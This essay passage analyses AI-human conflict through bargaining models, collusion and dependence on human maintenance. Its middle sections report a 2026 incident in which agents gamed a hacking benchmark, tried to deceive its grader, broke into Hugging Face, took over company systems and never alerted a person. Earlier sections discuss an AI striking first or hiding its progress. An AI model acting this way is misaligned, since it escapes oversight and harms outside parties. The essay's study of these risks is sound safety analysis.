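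If people fight at once, they can expect 0.4 × 6 − 0.1 = 2.3. If they wait, they can get at most the whole prize, 1, in the first period. The AI could then fight for the remaining five periods and expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 = 4.4, so it has no reason to accept less. That leaves people with 0.6 from those periods, so they fight at once because waiting is worth at most 1.6.

The AI can expect 3.5 from the early war and people 2.3, for a total of 5.8 out of a possible 6. A lasting split of 3.6 for the AI and 2.4 for people would be better for both. But under that split the AI would get only 3 over the last five periods, when it could get 4.4 by fighting. People can work this out in advance, so they have no reason to believe the AI's promise to keep to the split.

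In this example, people attack first, although neither side hates the other. An AI system that predicted the attack would have a reason to strike before people did, or to hide how fast it was improving.

The outcome depends heavily on the figures. If the AI's chance rose only to 0.75, people could get 2.35 by waiting, and a deal could hold. If war reduced each side's payoff by 0.5 instead of 0.1, people would get 1.9 by fighting and up to 2 by waiting. The danger is greatest when a side would lose little by fighting now and its opponent is about to become much stronger, a description that fits switching off an AI system early fairly well.

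### Why bargaining with machines could be harder

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours, perhaps because power is useful for so many goals. He thinks both of Fearon's problems would be worse between AI systems and people than between states.

He begins by arguing that the outcome of a war between AI systems and people would be hard to predict. A general can count an enemy's tanks, but nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of winning a war from its exam score. There has never been such a war to learn from, and biological weapons may not affect software. Developers also can't fully explain how their systems reach decisions, and those systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations.

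Goldstein recognises that a hard question need not lead to disagreement, because both sides might be equally unsure. But he expects AI systems and people to analyse evidence differently, and people to be overconfident. Someone who thinks an AI system can only be a docile tool will put the chance of beating it at 100% and see no point in offering it anything. LeCun came close to this view in 2019, when he predicted that a specialised guardian machine would always defeat a rogue one.

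The point about overconfidence is persuasive, but people might not know less about an AI system than about a foreign army. Developers can copy a model and watch how it reacts to a thousand different situations, which no spy can do with an enemy general. That advantage depends on the model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere, and some models already write that they may be in a test.

Goldstein's argument about shifts in power is stronger. AI systems tend to improve as developers give them more data and computing power, and some abilities may appear suddenly. AI systems may also help build better ones. States have gone to war over slower changes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, and some historians think Germany fought in 1914 partly because it feared Russia's growing strength. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon, which found that rational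 rivals may still be able to bargain through a gradual shift, so sudden jumps are the most worrying. In the six-period example, too, a rise to 0.75 leaves room for a deal but a rise to 0.9 does not.

Some deals would be difficult to make because they would change who is stronger. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI system in every later negotiation, and agreeing to do without one would weaken people. Goldstein expects the same difficulty over whether an AI system may improve itself, since even a limited right to do so would shift some power to it.

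A war between AI systems and people may also be harder to limit once it has started. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies can show restraint without a formal agreement if both recognise the same limits, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. These limits work best when each side can retaliate in the same way. A state may spare enemy cities to protect its own, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians to protect, and people may not be able to attack a data centre without hitting the human city around it.

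Goldstein suggests better measurement of AI capabilities and limits on how fast they grow, both of which follow directly from the model. He also suggests creating a separate state for AI systems, for instance in Antarctica, so that the two sides in a conflict could settle on borders. That seems a much worse idea at present, because it would give AI systems territory in order to limit a war that they may be in no position to fight.

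### Would rights to trade keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a legal remedy. They start from the fact that the law treats an AI system as its owner's property. A company whose AI system shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, just as it would replace any faulty software. If the old system resists, police and perhaps soldiers will take the company's side.

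They define a human attack as shutting down, retraining or taking total control of an AI system to stop it from pursuing its goals. An AI attack is anything an AI does that stops people from pursuing their goals. Each side can also ignore the other. The table gives the payoffs they invented, with the AI's first.

| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
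| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for people. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had ignored the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

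Salib and Goldstein show that giving AI systems a right not to be deleted could prevent conflict, but only with certain payoffs. People would still put the AI to work for them, and the right would guarantee it 1,500 for obeying while they kept 3,500. The AI would then rather obey than attack and get 1,000, and people would rather keep 3,500 than leave the AI alone and get 3,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share, and they couldn't give the AI more than 1,000 while keeping more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would respect a right that required them to give up so much.

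Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to fight would be useless, because the winner of a war could abolish the courts. But a court could enforce smaller contracts against either side, such as one in which an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. In their model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

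Trade makes peace possible in this model but doesn't guarantee it. As Salib and Goldstein say, mutual attack is still a stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. The more peaceful trade is worth, the less each side has to trust the other. If trade is worth 10,000 to each side, the AI should trade as long as it thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that people will do the same. If trade is worth 6,000, that chance must be more than 50%, and at 5,001 it must be about 99.9%.

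They also leave out discounting, which means giving less weight to later gains, and write that including it would, in general, only raise the number of trades needed. That is too optimistic, because if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000, and attacking for 5,000 is always better. Trading is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. The discount could well be that low if trades were frequent enough, but a small chance at each trade that the relationship will end has the same effect as a discount.

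Trade can solve the six-period problem. Suppose trade makes the prize 12% larger in every period, and this gain disappears if there is a war. People could now get up to 2.32 by waiting, slightly more than the 2.3 they would get by fighting. But if the AI could defeat people and still keep the extra 12%, waiting would be worth at most about 1.8 to people, and they would fight as before. So the effect of trade depends on whether the AI would lose something valuable by getting rid of its trading partners.

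Evidence that trade can reduce human conflict is encouraging, though it concerns parties that usually needed each other. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less conflict today between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups have a history of trade. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But trade does not guarantee peace, since Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

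A more direct objection is that property would make AI systems more powerful, because they could spend their earnings on weapons, political influence or the computing power to improve themselves. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI system able to win a war might still gain more from trade. They would also revoke an AI system's rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous, and they oppose giving AI systems rights to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private. These limits seem essential to the proposal, but they bring back the commitment problem, because people would have to enforce them against systems that were getting richer and perhaps stronger.

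### More than two players

Humanity is made up of many actors with different interests. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company gets most of the benefit when it shuts down a misaligned AI system, while the risk of retaliation falls largely on everyone else. This resembles an explanation for war that Fearon set aside, in which leaders gain from a war while others suffer the harm.

More players can also make trust harder. Suppose an AI system deals with 20 companies and governments, each of which has a 95% chance of keeping the peace, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 keep it is only 36%. If a single breach would be as bad for the AI as an attack by all of humanity, a 36% chance is too low when trade is worth 6,000, but high enough when it is worth 10,000. In practice, one breach would often be less serious, because the AI could sue the company that cheated it and keep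 trading with the other 19. This is a good argument for using contracts and courts rather than a single treaty.

AI systems may also be divided among themselves. Salib and Goldstein think that copies of one system with identical goals could act together, but rival systems might take different sides, and people could ally with some of them. If two groups of people were in conflict and each had an AI system that served it faithfully, those systems would be in conflict too, even though neither was misaligned.

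### When an AI would not need to bargain

Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He compares a far stronger system to a person stepping on an anthill, who has no reason to negotiate. Fearon's formula gives the same result. If an AI system had a 99% chance of winning and its losses from a war equaled only 0.1% of the prize's value, it could expect to gain 98.9% of that value by fighting, so the best deal open to people would leave them about 1%. If it were certain to win without losses, people would have nothing to bargain with.

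In this model, people could therefore lose control peacefully. If they saw that they would lose a fight and handed over 99% of everything, AI systems would have taken over without an uprising.

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain worthwhile even when AI systems are better than people at every task. An AI system might be quicker at maintaining servers, for example, but still leave that work to people because it had a more valuable use for its computing power. A surgeon who types fast employs a typist for the same reason, which economists call comparative advantage. But that reason would disappear if a machine did the typing for less than the typist needs to buy food. Salib and Goldstein accept that the rights they propose will do little good once people have no comparative advantage left.

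The model also assumes that each side's goals stay the same, which may not be true of present AI systems. A little further training can undo what a system learned earlier, as it did in the experiment with imaginary trading ships. A promise from such a system may therefore mean little after its next update, even if it was in some sense sincere. Governments also change their goals, but they usually remain bound by earlier treaties and debts. Nobody has yet worked out whether a new version of an AI system should inherit the old version's contracts.

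### A model made for states

Fearon wrote about states, and one could object that applying his model to machines is another projection of human conflict. Territory, surprise attacks and peace treaties all come from human history. Goldstein partly concedes this when he says that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or land.

The objection applies more to the numbers people put into the formula than to the formula itself, which needs only two parties that want different things and can hurt each other at some cost. In Salib and Goldstein's table, the AI gains a great deal by defeating people, as a conquering state might. If it gained only 2,500 instead of 5,000, it would do better to leave them alone as long as they left it alone. An AI system with a limited task, or one that didn't mind being switched off, might gain nothing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs would produce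 other games, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their table can help us find out what could cause a war, but we can't use it to estimate how likely one is.

People may be less cool-headed than the model assumes. Goldstein warns that if AI systems take many people's jobs, political leaders might start a conflict with them as a distraction, as some historians think Argentina's rulers did when they invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. Projection could also lead to conflict. People convinced by films that machines were about to revolt might attack first, and an AI system that was good at predicting them would then have a new reason to defend itself.

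## Whether many AI systems could act together

An uprising needs many AI systems to turn against people at about the same time. They could exchange messages and agree on a plan, which is what people usually picture. Copies of one model could also reach the same decision separately, because they reason alike. Or many systems could go wrong at once from a shared cause, such as a flaw in their training, without any of them taking the others into account, which is called correlated failure.

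People monitoring AI systems' messages might catch a conspiracy, but they would have no messages to read if the systems acted together without communicating. The odds of the systems acting together also depend heavily on which of these two ways they would do it.

### Ten systems and one flaw

Suppose a revolt succeeds only if ten systems all join, and each has a 10% chance of joining. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten join is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If they always make the same decision, the chance is one in ten.

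Real systems would fall in between, but even a small chance of a shared flaw can greatly raise the chance that all of them join. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all ten have a flaw that makes them join, and that otherwise each joins independently with a probability of about 9%. Each system still has a 10% chance of joining overall, but the chance that all ten join is about 1%, a hundred million times higher than with full independence. Testing the systems one at a time would not reveal the difference.

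Much also depends on how many systems a revolt needs.

| Systems that must join, out of ten | Chance if they decide independently | Chance if they always act alike |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 10% |
| At least three | 7% | 10% |
| All ten | One in ten billion | 10% |

Variety among AI systems makes it more likely that at least one misbehaves, but less likely that all of them do. It gives little protection if three systems out of ten control enough for an uprising to succeed.

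### Drexler's case for variety

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued for years that advanced AI systems need not act together. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected advanced AI to consist of many services, each built for a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a part, rather than one agent with far-reaching goals. In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), he challenged the worry that very capable systems would work together against people, so that nobody could safely use one to check another.

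Drexler thinks developers can make collusion difficult by training systems on different data and for different tasks, limiting their memory and communication, and assigning some of them to look for faults in the work of others. A system that tried to conspire would then have to recruit partners without a reliable way to predict which of them would expose it.

His argument is strongest when systems differ, but those from different companies may be more alike than they appear. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Sharing wrong answers on a test is very different from joining a revolt, but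 the finding is a reason not to treat systems from five companies as independent of one another.

In the extreme case, the systems are copies of one model. In *Subversion via Focal Points* (2025), Järviniemi told two copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to get harmful code past a check, with one copy preparing the author of the code and the other preparing the checker. They had to settle on the same secret signal without communicating. They usually failed but sometimes succeeded. The experiment tested their ability to collude, but because they were told to do so, it didn't test whether they would try on their own.

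*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Hammond, Chan and colleagues, separates collusion from two other ways groups of agents can cause harm. Agents with the same aim may get in each other's way, and agents with different aims may fight. Both could hurt bystanders, but they would make an uprising harder to organise, so a world with many AI agents could be quite dangerous without being close to a revolt.

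### Failure without a plot

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano described how machines might turn on people together without having agreed to. The first half of the essay is about a slow loss of control, and the second half is about a sudden one.

He suggested that training might produce systems that seek influence, even if nobody intended it. Such a system would behave well as long as good behaviour kept it in use, so it would pass the same tests as a system without that aim. People would notice and fix some failures, but this might remove the clumsy influence-seekers and leave the subtle ones.

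Then a shock occurs, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems go wrong, which worsens the disturbance and pushes other systems into conditions they were never trained for. Eventually so many systems are failing that people could not recover. Systems that had behaved well to keep their positions no longer benefit from doing so, and each does better by taking what it can.

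A bank run works in much the same way. Depositors don't have to conspire, because each has a reason to withdraw money once enough others seem likely to. In Christiano's story, too, the crisis leads the AI systems to act together without the secret agreement they would have in a film.

Ordinary software already fails in this correlated way. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Macs and Linux machines kept running, which illustrates Drexler's point about variety. Engineers repaired most of the damage within days. Christiano's scenario is much worse because the failing systems would also be trying to gain from the failure. That would require large numbers of influence-seeking systems, and the CrowdStrike outage gives no evidence that these will exist.

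### The message board

The best evidence on whether AI agents can act together comes from the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine its agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on the agents' messages to each other and on about 1,300 transcripts that included their written reasoning.

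OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant each to work alone. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents went on to discuss with each other.

On 8 July, an agent stuck on such a task left a request for ideas in a shared system where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

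They also became organised. One agent with an unusually large budget handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had at some point taken on work that traced back to it. The agents invented rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing each other's plans, and later a way to sign messages so that nobody could impersonate them. Agents often followed these rules sensibly, but not always. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

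Most of this effort went into cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would inspect their records and fail any agent that had cheated. So they tried to fool the grader, and some began looking for information about it at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. On 11 July one agent found a way in. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack.

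As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents treated as a threat. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first evening and received full marks.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the grader worked and were less interested in stealing answers. They had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found an interest in the grader in 97 cases and an interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It identified the grader as the main reason for about 60 agents, and the solutions or records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and the categories overlap. OpenAI's own report puts more weight on the search for solutions, as did Fortune (2026) in July, before the investigation, but in both accounts the agents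 wanted to pass a test.

### All three routes at once

The agents communicated, but about 95% of those in the attack were also copies of a single internal research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. Agents often understood messages that seem far too short for an outsider to follow, perhaps because they were the same model working on similar tasks. Two of them appear to have independently invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart.

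The agents' behavior also had shared causes. Impossible tasks pushed many agents towards cheating at the same time, and a mistaken belief about the grader then gave hundreds of them the same reason to attack. OpenAI had also trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate. It later found that training had sometimes led agents to improvise ways to communicate, and had reinforced this.

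This makes it misleading to count the 700 as 700 separate decisions. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. One of them wrote that attacking an outside company was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

It is just as telling that none of the 1,200 agents alerted a person. Drexler's would-be conspirator has to worry about informers, and this group had none. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of alerting a person, the chance of no alerts would be about six in a million. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that even considered it, and they typically wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no one to report to.

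That doesn't refute Drexler's proposal, which might still work if developers followed it. OpenAI had met few of his conditions. The agents were nearly identical, they had found a channel that nobody was watching properly, and nobody had given them a reason or an easy way to report each other. But OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart and failed, so a developer can't assume that its systems are isolated just because it designed them to be.

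Using different models would probably help, but it is uncertain how much. GPT-5.6 Sol joined the same attack, and Wijk and colleagues mention similar improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of a company system, although the two groups had made no agreement.

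### How far this was from a revolt

The break-in showed that AI agents can recruit hundreds of others within days, divide up work and carry out an attack that their developer had not asked for. OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". But the agents showed no ambition to rule. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

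Some agents gave up their own chances to help the group. To learn about the grader, the organisers looked for volunteers to run experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task or end its run. One organiser told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". This seems to conflict with the prediction that agents will protect their own existence, but many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing a forbidden answer. A group of near-identical copies may also be able to reach its goal without any particular copy.

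Ethical objections sometimes changed what the agents did. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to private data, and put the idea to the board. A third vetoed it as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and the email was never sent. The agent that vetoed it had also found the way into Hugging Face. Such restraint was rare, but it suggests that the agents had limits, though strange ones.

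They tried hard to deceive the automated grader but rarely tried to deceive people, as Greenblatt (2026) also stressed in a summary for Redwood. This counts against seeing them as the patient influence-seekers described in Christiano's essay, because such systems would care a great deal about what people knew.

This evidence has gaps. The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, but the agents' takeover of some of OpenAI's own systems continued until 19 July. Outsiders have therefore examined the agents' motive least for the stage that most resembled a seizure of power. The investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, whose analysis they found often favoured the agents. Readers on the forum LessWrong,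 commenting on *Brief independent investigation*, objected that OpenAI had set the scope and could remove confidential material, and one argued that nobody should call such a report independent.

Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. "Warning shot" seems a fair description of what the agents could do together. Whether a worse event would come without further warning depends on the agents' motives, and we can't determine that from this incident.

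### "We would switch it off"

Many people think the obvious answer to a machine revolt is to pull the plug. A 2017 column in Scientific American quotes Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman: "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He then asked whether people wouldn't turn the computers off. The same column cites the roboticist Alan Winfield, who listed a series of events that would all have to happen before AI became a serious problem, ending with people failing to pull the plug. He thought the whole series improbable.

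This reply assumes that someone notices, has the authority to act, and isn't stopped by fear of falling behind rivals. The events of 2026 tested all three assumptions.

OpenAI noticed parts of the problem early. Agents were leaving each other notes by mid-May, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, where they found agents using a message board and probing the internal network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

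On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared system. The next day OpenAI discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of the system, took it offline and cancelled their credentials. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand that agents had been communicating or why it mattered, and the tests restarted on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, agents had built the board that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

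OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A large share of the agents, including all the main organisers, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it connected its agents with the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

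Schmidt was therefore half right. People noticed more than once, but they either didn't connect what they had seen or didn't think it was serious enough. Large organisations often fail this way, and it can happen even when a machine isn't good at hiding.

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked the test, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything running on that family of models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model, but it found another version from the same family still running on 29 July. In August it announced a wider slowdown, including a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models.

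These pauses show that a company can stop its own systems, at least when doing so causes fairly little disruption. The main model was an internal prototype that few people used, and OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data. A company would hesitate much longer before switching off a model that hospitals or banks relied on, and Christiano's crisis would come when they relied on it most.

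Each pause bound only OpenAI, so the pauses are weaker evidence about rivals. Suppose five leading developers must all stop to make the world safer, and each has an independent 80% chance of stopping. The chance that all five stop is only 33%. If one carries on, the others have lost time and money and the danger remains. Machines trying to start a revolt face the same problem, since they also need many parties to act together.

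Correlation can also help people, because a public disaster gives every company and government the same reason to act at the same time. The Los Angeles Times reported that several AI executives endorsed slowing development after the summer's incidents, though endorsing a slowdown is much easier than being the first to stop. A warning also helps only if it comes, people hear about it, and the next disaster isn't already too large to contain.

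### A swarm on the internet

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of "taking over" the internet. He meant a botnet, a network of computers that someone controls through malicious software, usually without the owners' knowledge. It could cause billions of dollars in damage. According to the Los Angeles Times, it could also attack power grids, water supplies, transport and banks, killing people without threatening humanity's survival.

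This would be a much harder test of the switch-off reply than anything at OpenAI. The infected machines would belong to millions of people and companies in many countries, and nobody has the authority to turn them all off. The agents directing the botnet would still need powerful chips to run on, so people could try to cut off those chips instead, if they could find them.

Some experts told the newspaper that the idea of bots overrunning the whole internet is far-fetched because the internet is so divided. This is a good argument, since its many separate networks run different software and a single flaw rarely affects them all. The CrowdStrike update, for example, did not affect Macs. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face found several flaws and shared them, so they did not depend on a single one.

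A swarm could do great harm without taking over the whole internet. In October 2016, a botnet called Mirai, made up largely of hacked cameras and home routers, made Twitter, Netflix and other major sites unreachable for hours by attacking one company that helped browsers find them. Amodei could therefore be right about the billions of dollars in damage, even though the experts are probably right about a literal takeover of the internet.

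A criminal or a government could also direct such a swarm, which would make it a weapon rather than a revolt. If agents built one on their own while pursuing a badly designed task, companies, network operators and governments would have to work together to stop them. They have done so against criminal botnets, such as Emotet in 2021, but it is harder than stopping one company's agents. In July, OpenAI took weeks to stop its own models, even though it only needed its own staff to act.

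## What AI systems still need from people

A swarm of AI agents that nobody could switch off would still depend on people to maintain the machines it ran on. Power stations need fuel, chips need cooling, and parts wear out. An uprising that killed or drove off the people who do this work would soon shut down its own computers, unless machines could already do the work. Some researchers expect machines to be able to do it within about ten years, while others think it will take half a century or may never happen.

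### From the power station to the quartz mine

AI models run on chips in data centres. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, so the cooling has to run whenever they do. Large data centres have backup generators, but usually with fuel for only a day or two. After that they depend on the grid. Grid operators match supply to demand from minute to minute, crews repair lines after storms, and other workers keep many power stations supplied with fuel.

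Chips last for years, but replacing them takes a long chain of work. Miners dig very pure quartz, which manufacturers make into crucibles for melting silicon. The silicon hardens into crystals, which are sliced into wafers. Fabrication plants then print circuits on the wafers with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. Some suppliers in this chain have almost no substitute. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines those chips require. Much of the purest quartz comes from around the town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where flooding from Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in September 2024.

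| What a model needs | What people do | When it would matter if they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Balance the grid, supply fuel, repair lines | Hours to weeks |
| Cooling and servers | Replace worn pumps, fans and circuit boards | Weeks to months |
| New chips | Run, adjust and repair the machines in fabs | Years |
| Raw materials | Mine, refine and ship quartz, metals and gases | Years |

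These times are rough, and a data centre beside a hydroelectric dam might run for much longer than most. If everyone died, AI systems would still have every chip in the world, including unused ones. They could put off making new chips for years, so their first problem would be keeping the power on.

### Why killing the maintainers would backfire

A physicist who helped set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey uses this dependence to argue against a Hollywood-style war. In Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, he points out that cutting the power, the cooling or the network would stop the machine in most scenarios. He adds that a system that understood the world better than people do might see that destroying the industry that supports it would be self-defeating.

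The more an AI system needs to keep running, the more reason it has to keep its maintainers alive. This is a good argument because it doesn't require the system to be kind.

However, the argument holds only if the system foresees the consequences and cares about them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a check that OpenAI had apparently never switched on, and some of them accepted the end of their own runs to help the others. Agents like those might damage a power grid without any plan for surviving the result. The argument also stops applying once machines can do the maintenance themselves, which is why the physicist limits it to the foreseeable future.

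### Cotra's test

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, has tried to define when that protection would end. In January 2026 she proposed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems would be self-sufficient if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Her test covers the whole physical system that supports them, including chips, factories, power plants and robots.

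AI systems would need constant repair work just to stay switched on. They could multiply at first by making their own code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to build more chips and power plants, which would mean running the whole supply chain, starting with the quartz mines. Over longer periods they would need new materials when the old ones ran out, and protection against hazards such as geomagnetic storms and pollution from their own industry. Cotra says that no AI system of early 2026 came close to doing all this.

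Cotra chose this test because it relates to extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before they were self-sufficient "would be taking themselves down with us", so a system that meant to survive would have to pass the test first. She thinks AI systems might take over the world before passing it, and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. In her view, they might then become self-sufficient partly by deceiving or coercing people into building what they needed.

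An AI could have the necessary abilities and still fail the test. Suppose a model could run a power plant by directing robots, but people still ran the plants and few robots existed. If everyone died, the grid might fail before the model could build and deploy robots. Cotra likes this feature of the test because she expects companies to automate their work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities existed. Many sceptics think deployment would take decades.

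### Hands and brains

One of those sceptics is Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and has long covered self-driving cars. He and Cotra debated her forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* in 2026. She thought AI would more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee put the chance of that happening within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate was fifty years, and he saw a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

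Lee's doubts come from watching robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he had visited a university campus where Starship's wheeled delivery robots carried lunch to students at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repairs, human labour and thin profits. He added that Waymo's driverless taxis now work, but that the company will need years to replace most taxi drivers.

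Lee's two examples can't establish a general rule, and both concern robots that share streets and pavements with the public. A robot inside a chip factory would face fewer legal obstacles, but it would need to do much more than drive, so the examples may understate the technical difficulty.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about what makes humanoid robots so limited. Cotra leans towards thinking that the problem is mainly their brains. If she is right, better AI could make thousands of existing robots useful without changing their bodies. Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubted that it would have the bodies. He said dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is hard because the robot must apply exactly the right force. A human hand does this with a great many touch sensors and precise movements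 in many directions.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who began building humanoids at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1992, points out in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. When he wrote in September 2025, nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual jobs as well, and more cheaply, within decades.

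Companies such as Tesla and Figure hope to overcome the problem by training robots on videos of people using their hands. Brooks objects that a video contains no record of touch or force. He also disputes the comparison with language models and speech recognition, which learned from huge amounts of data but also relied on human engineering. Speech recognition systems, for instance, first process the sound using methods from decades of telephone research into what a listener needs to hear. A robot can learn to fold towels from demonstrations because folding needs little force and only one to three centimetres of precision. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson has listed harder tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

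Brooks has a commercial interest, since his company sells warehouse robots that move on wheels, and investors have asked him why he doesn't build humanoids. His evidence about hands is still strong, but it is weaker evidence that self-sufficient AI is far away, because a machine economy could change the work to suit the hands. Lee himself suggested that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned another reply, that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, much as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lidar and radar.

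Tesla's experience with Optimus suggests that both Cotra and Lee have a point. In October 2026 Elon Musk put off customer deliveries until late 2027, blaming the robot's hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same difficulties. According to Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase*, Tesla plans to build between 10,000 and 20,000 robots just for training, since data from its cars can't teach a robot to grasp, lift and turn things. This plan suggests that the robots need better AI as well as better hands.

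### A robot that wears out

Lee's other objection to current robot bodies is that they wear out too quickly. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Musk has run into the same problem. According to Playtech, his robot's fingers must survive millions of movements, and he said there was no point in selling a robot that breaks down within weeks.

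Frequent repairs cost a factory owner money, but they could bring a robot fleet to a halt if there were no people to help maintain it. Suppose each robot works for 160 hours before it breaks, and repairing it takes 40 hours of other robots' labour, including making the parts. The fleet then spends a quarter of its working time on repairs. If each repair takes 200 hours instead, robots break faster than the others can repair them, and a fleet of any size eventually stops working.

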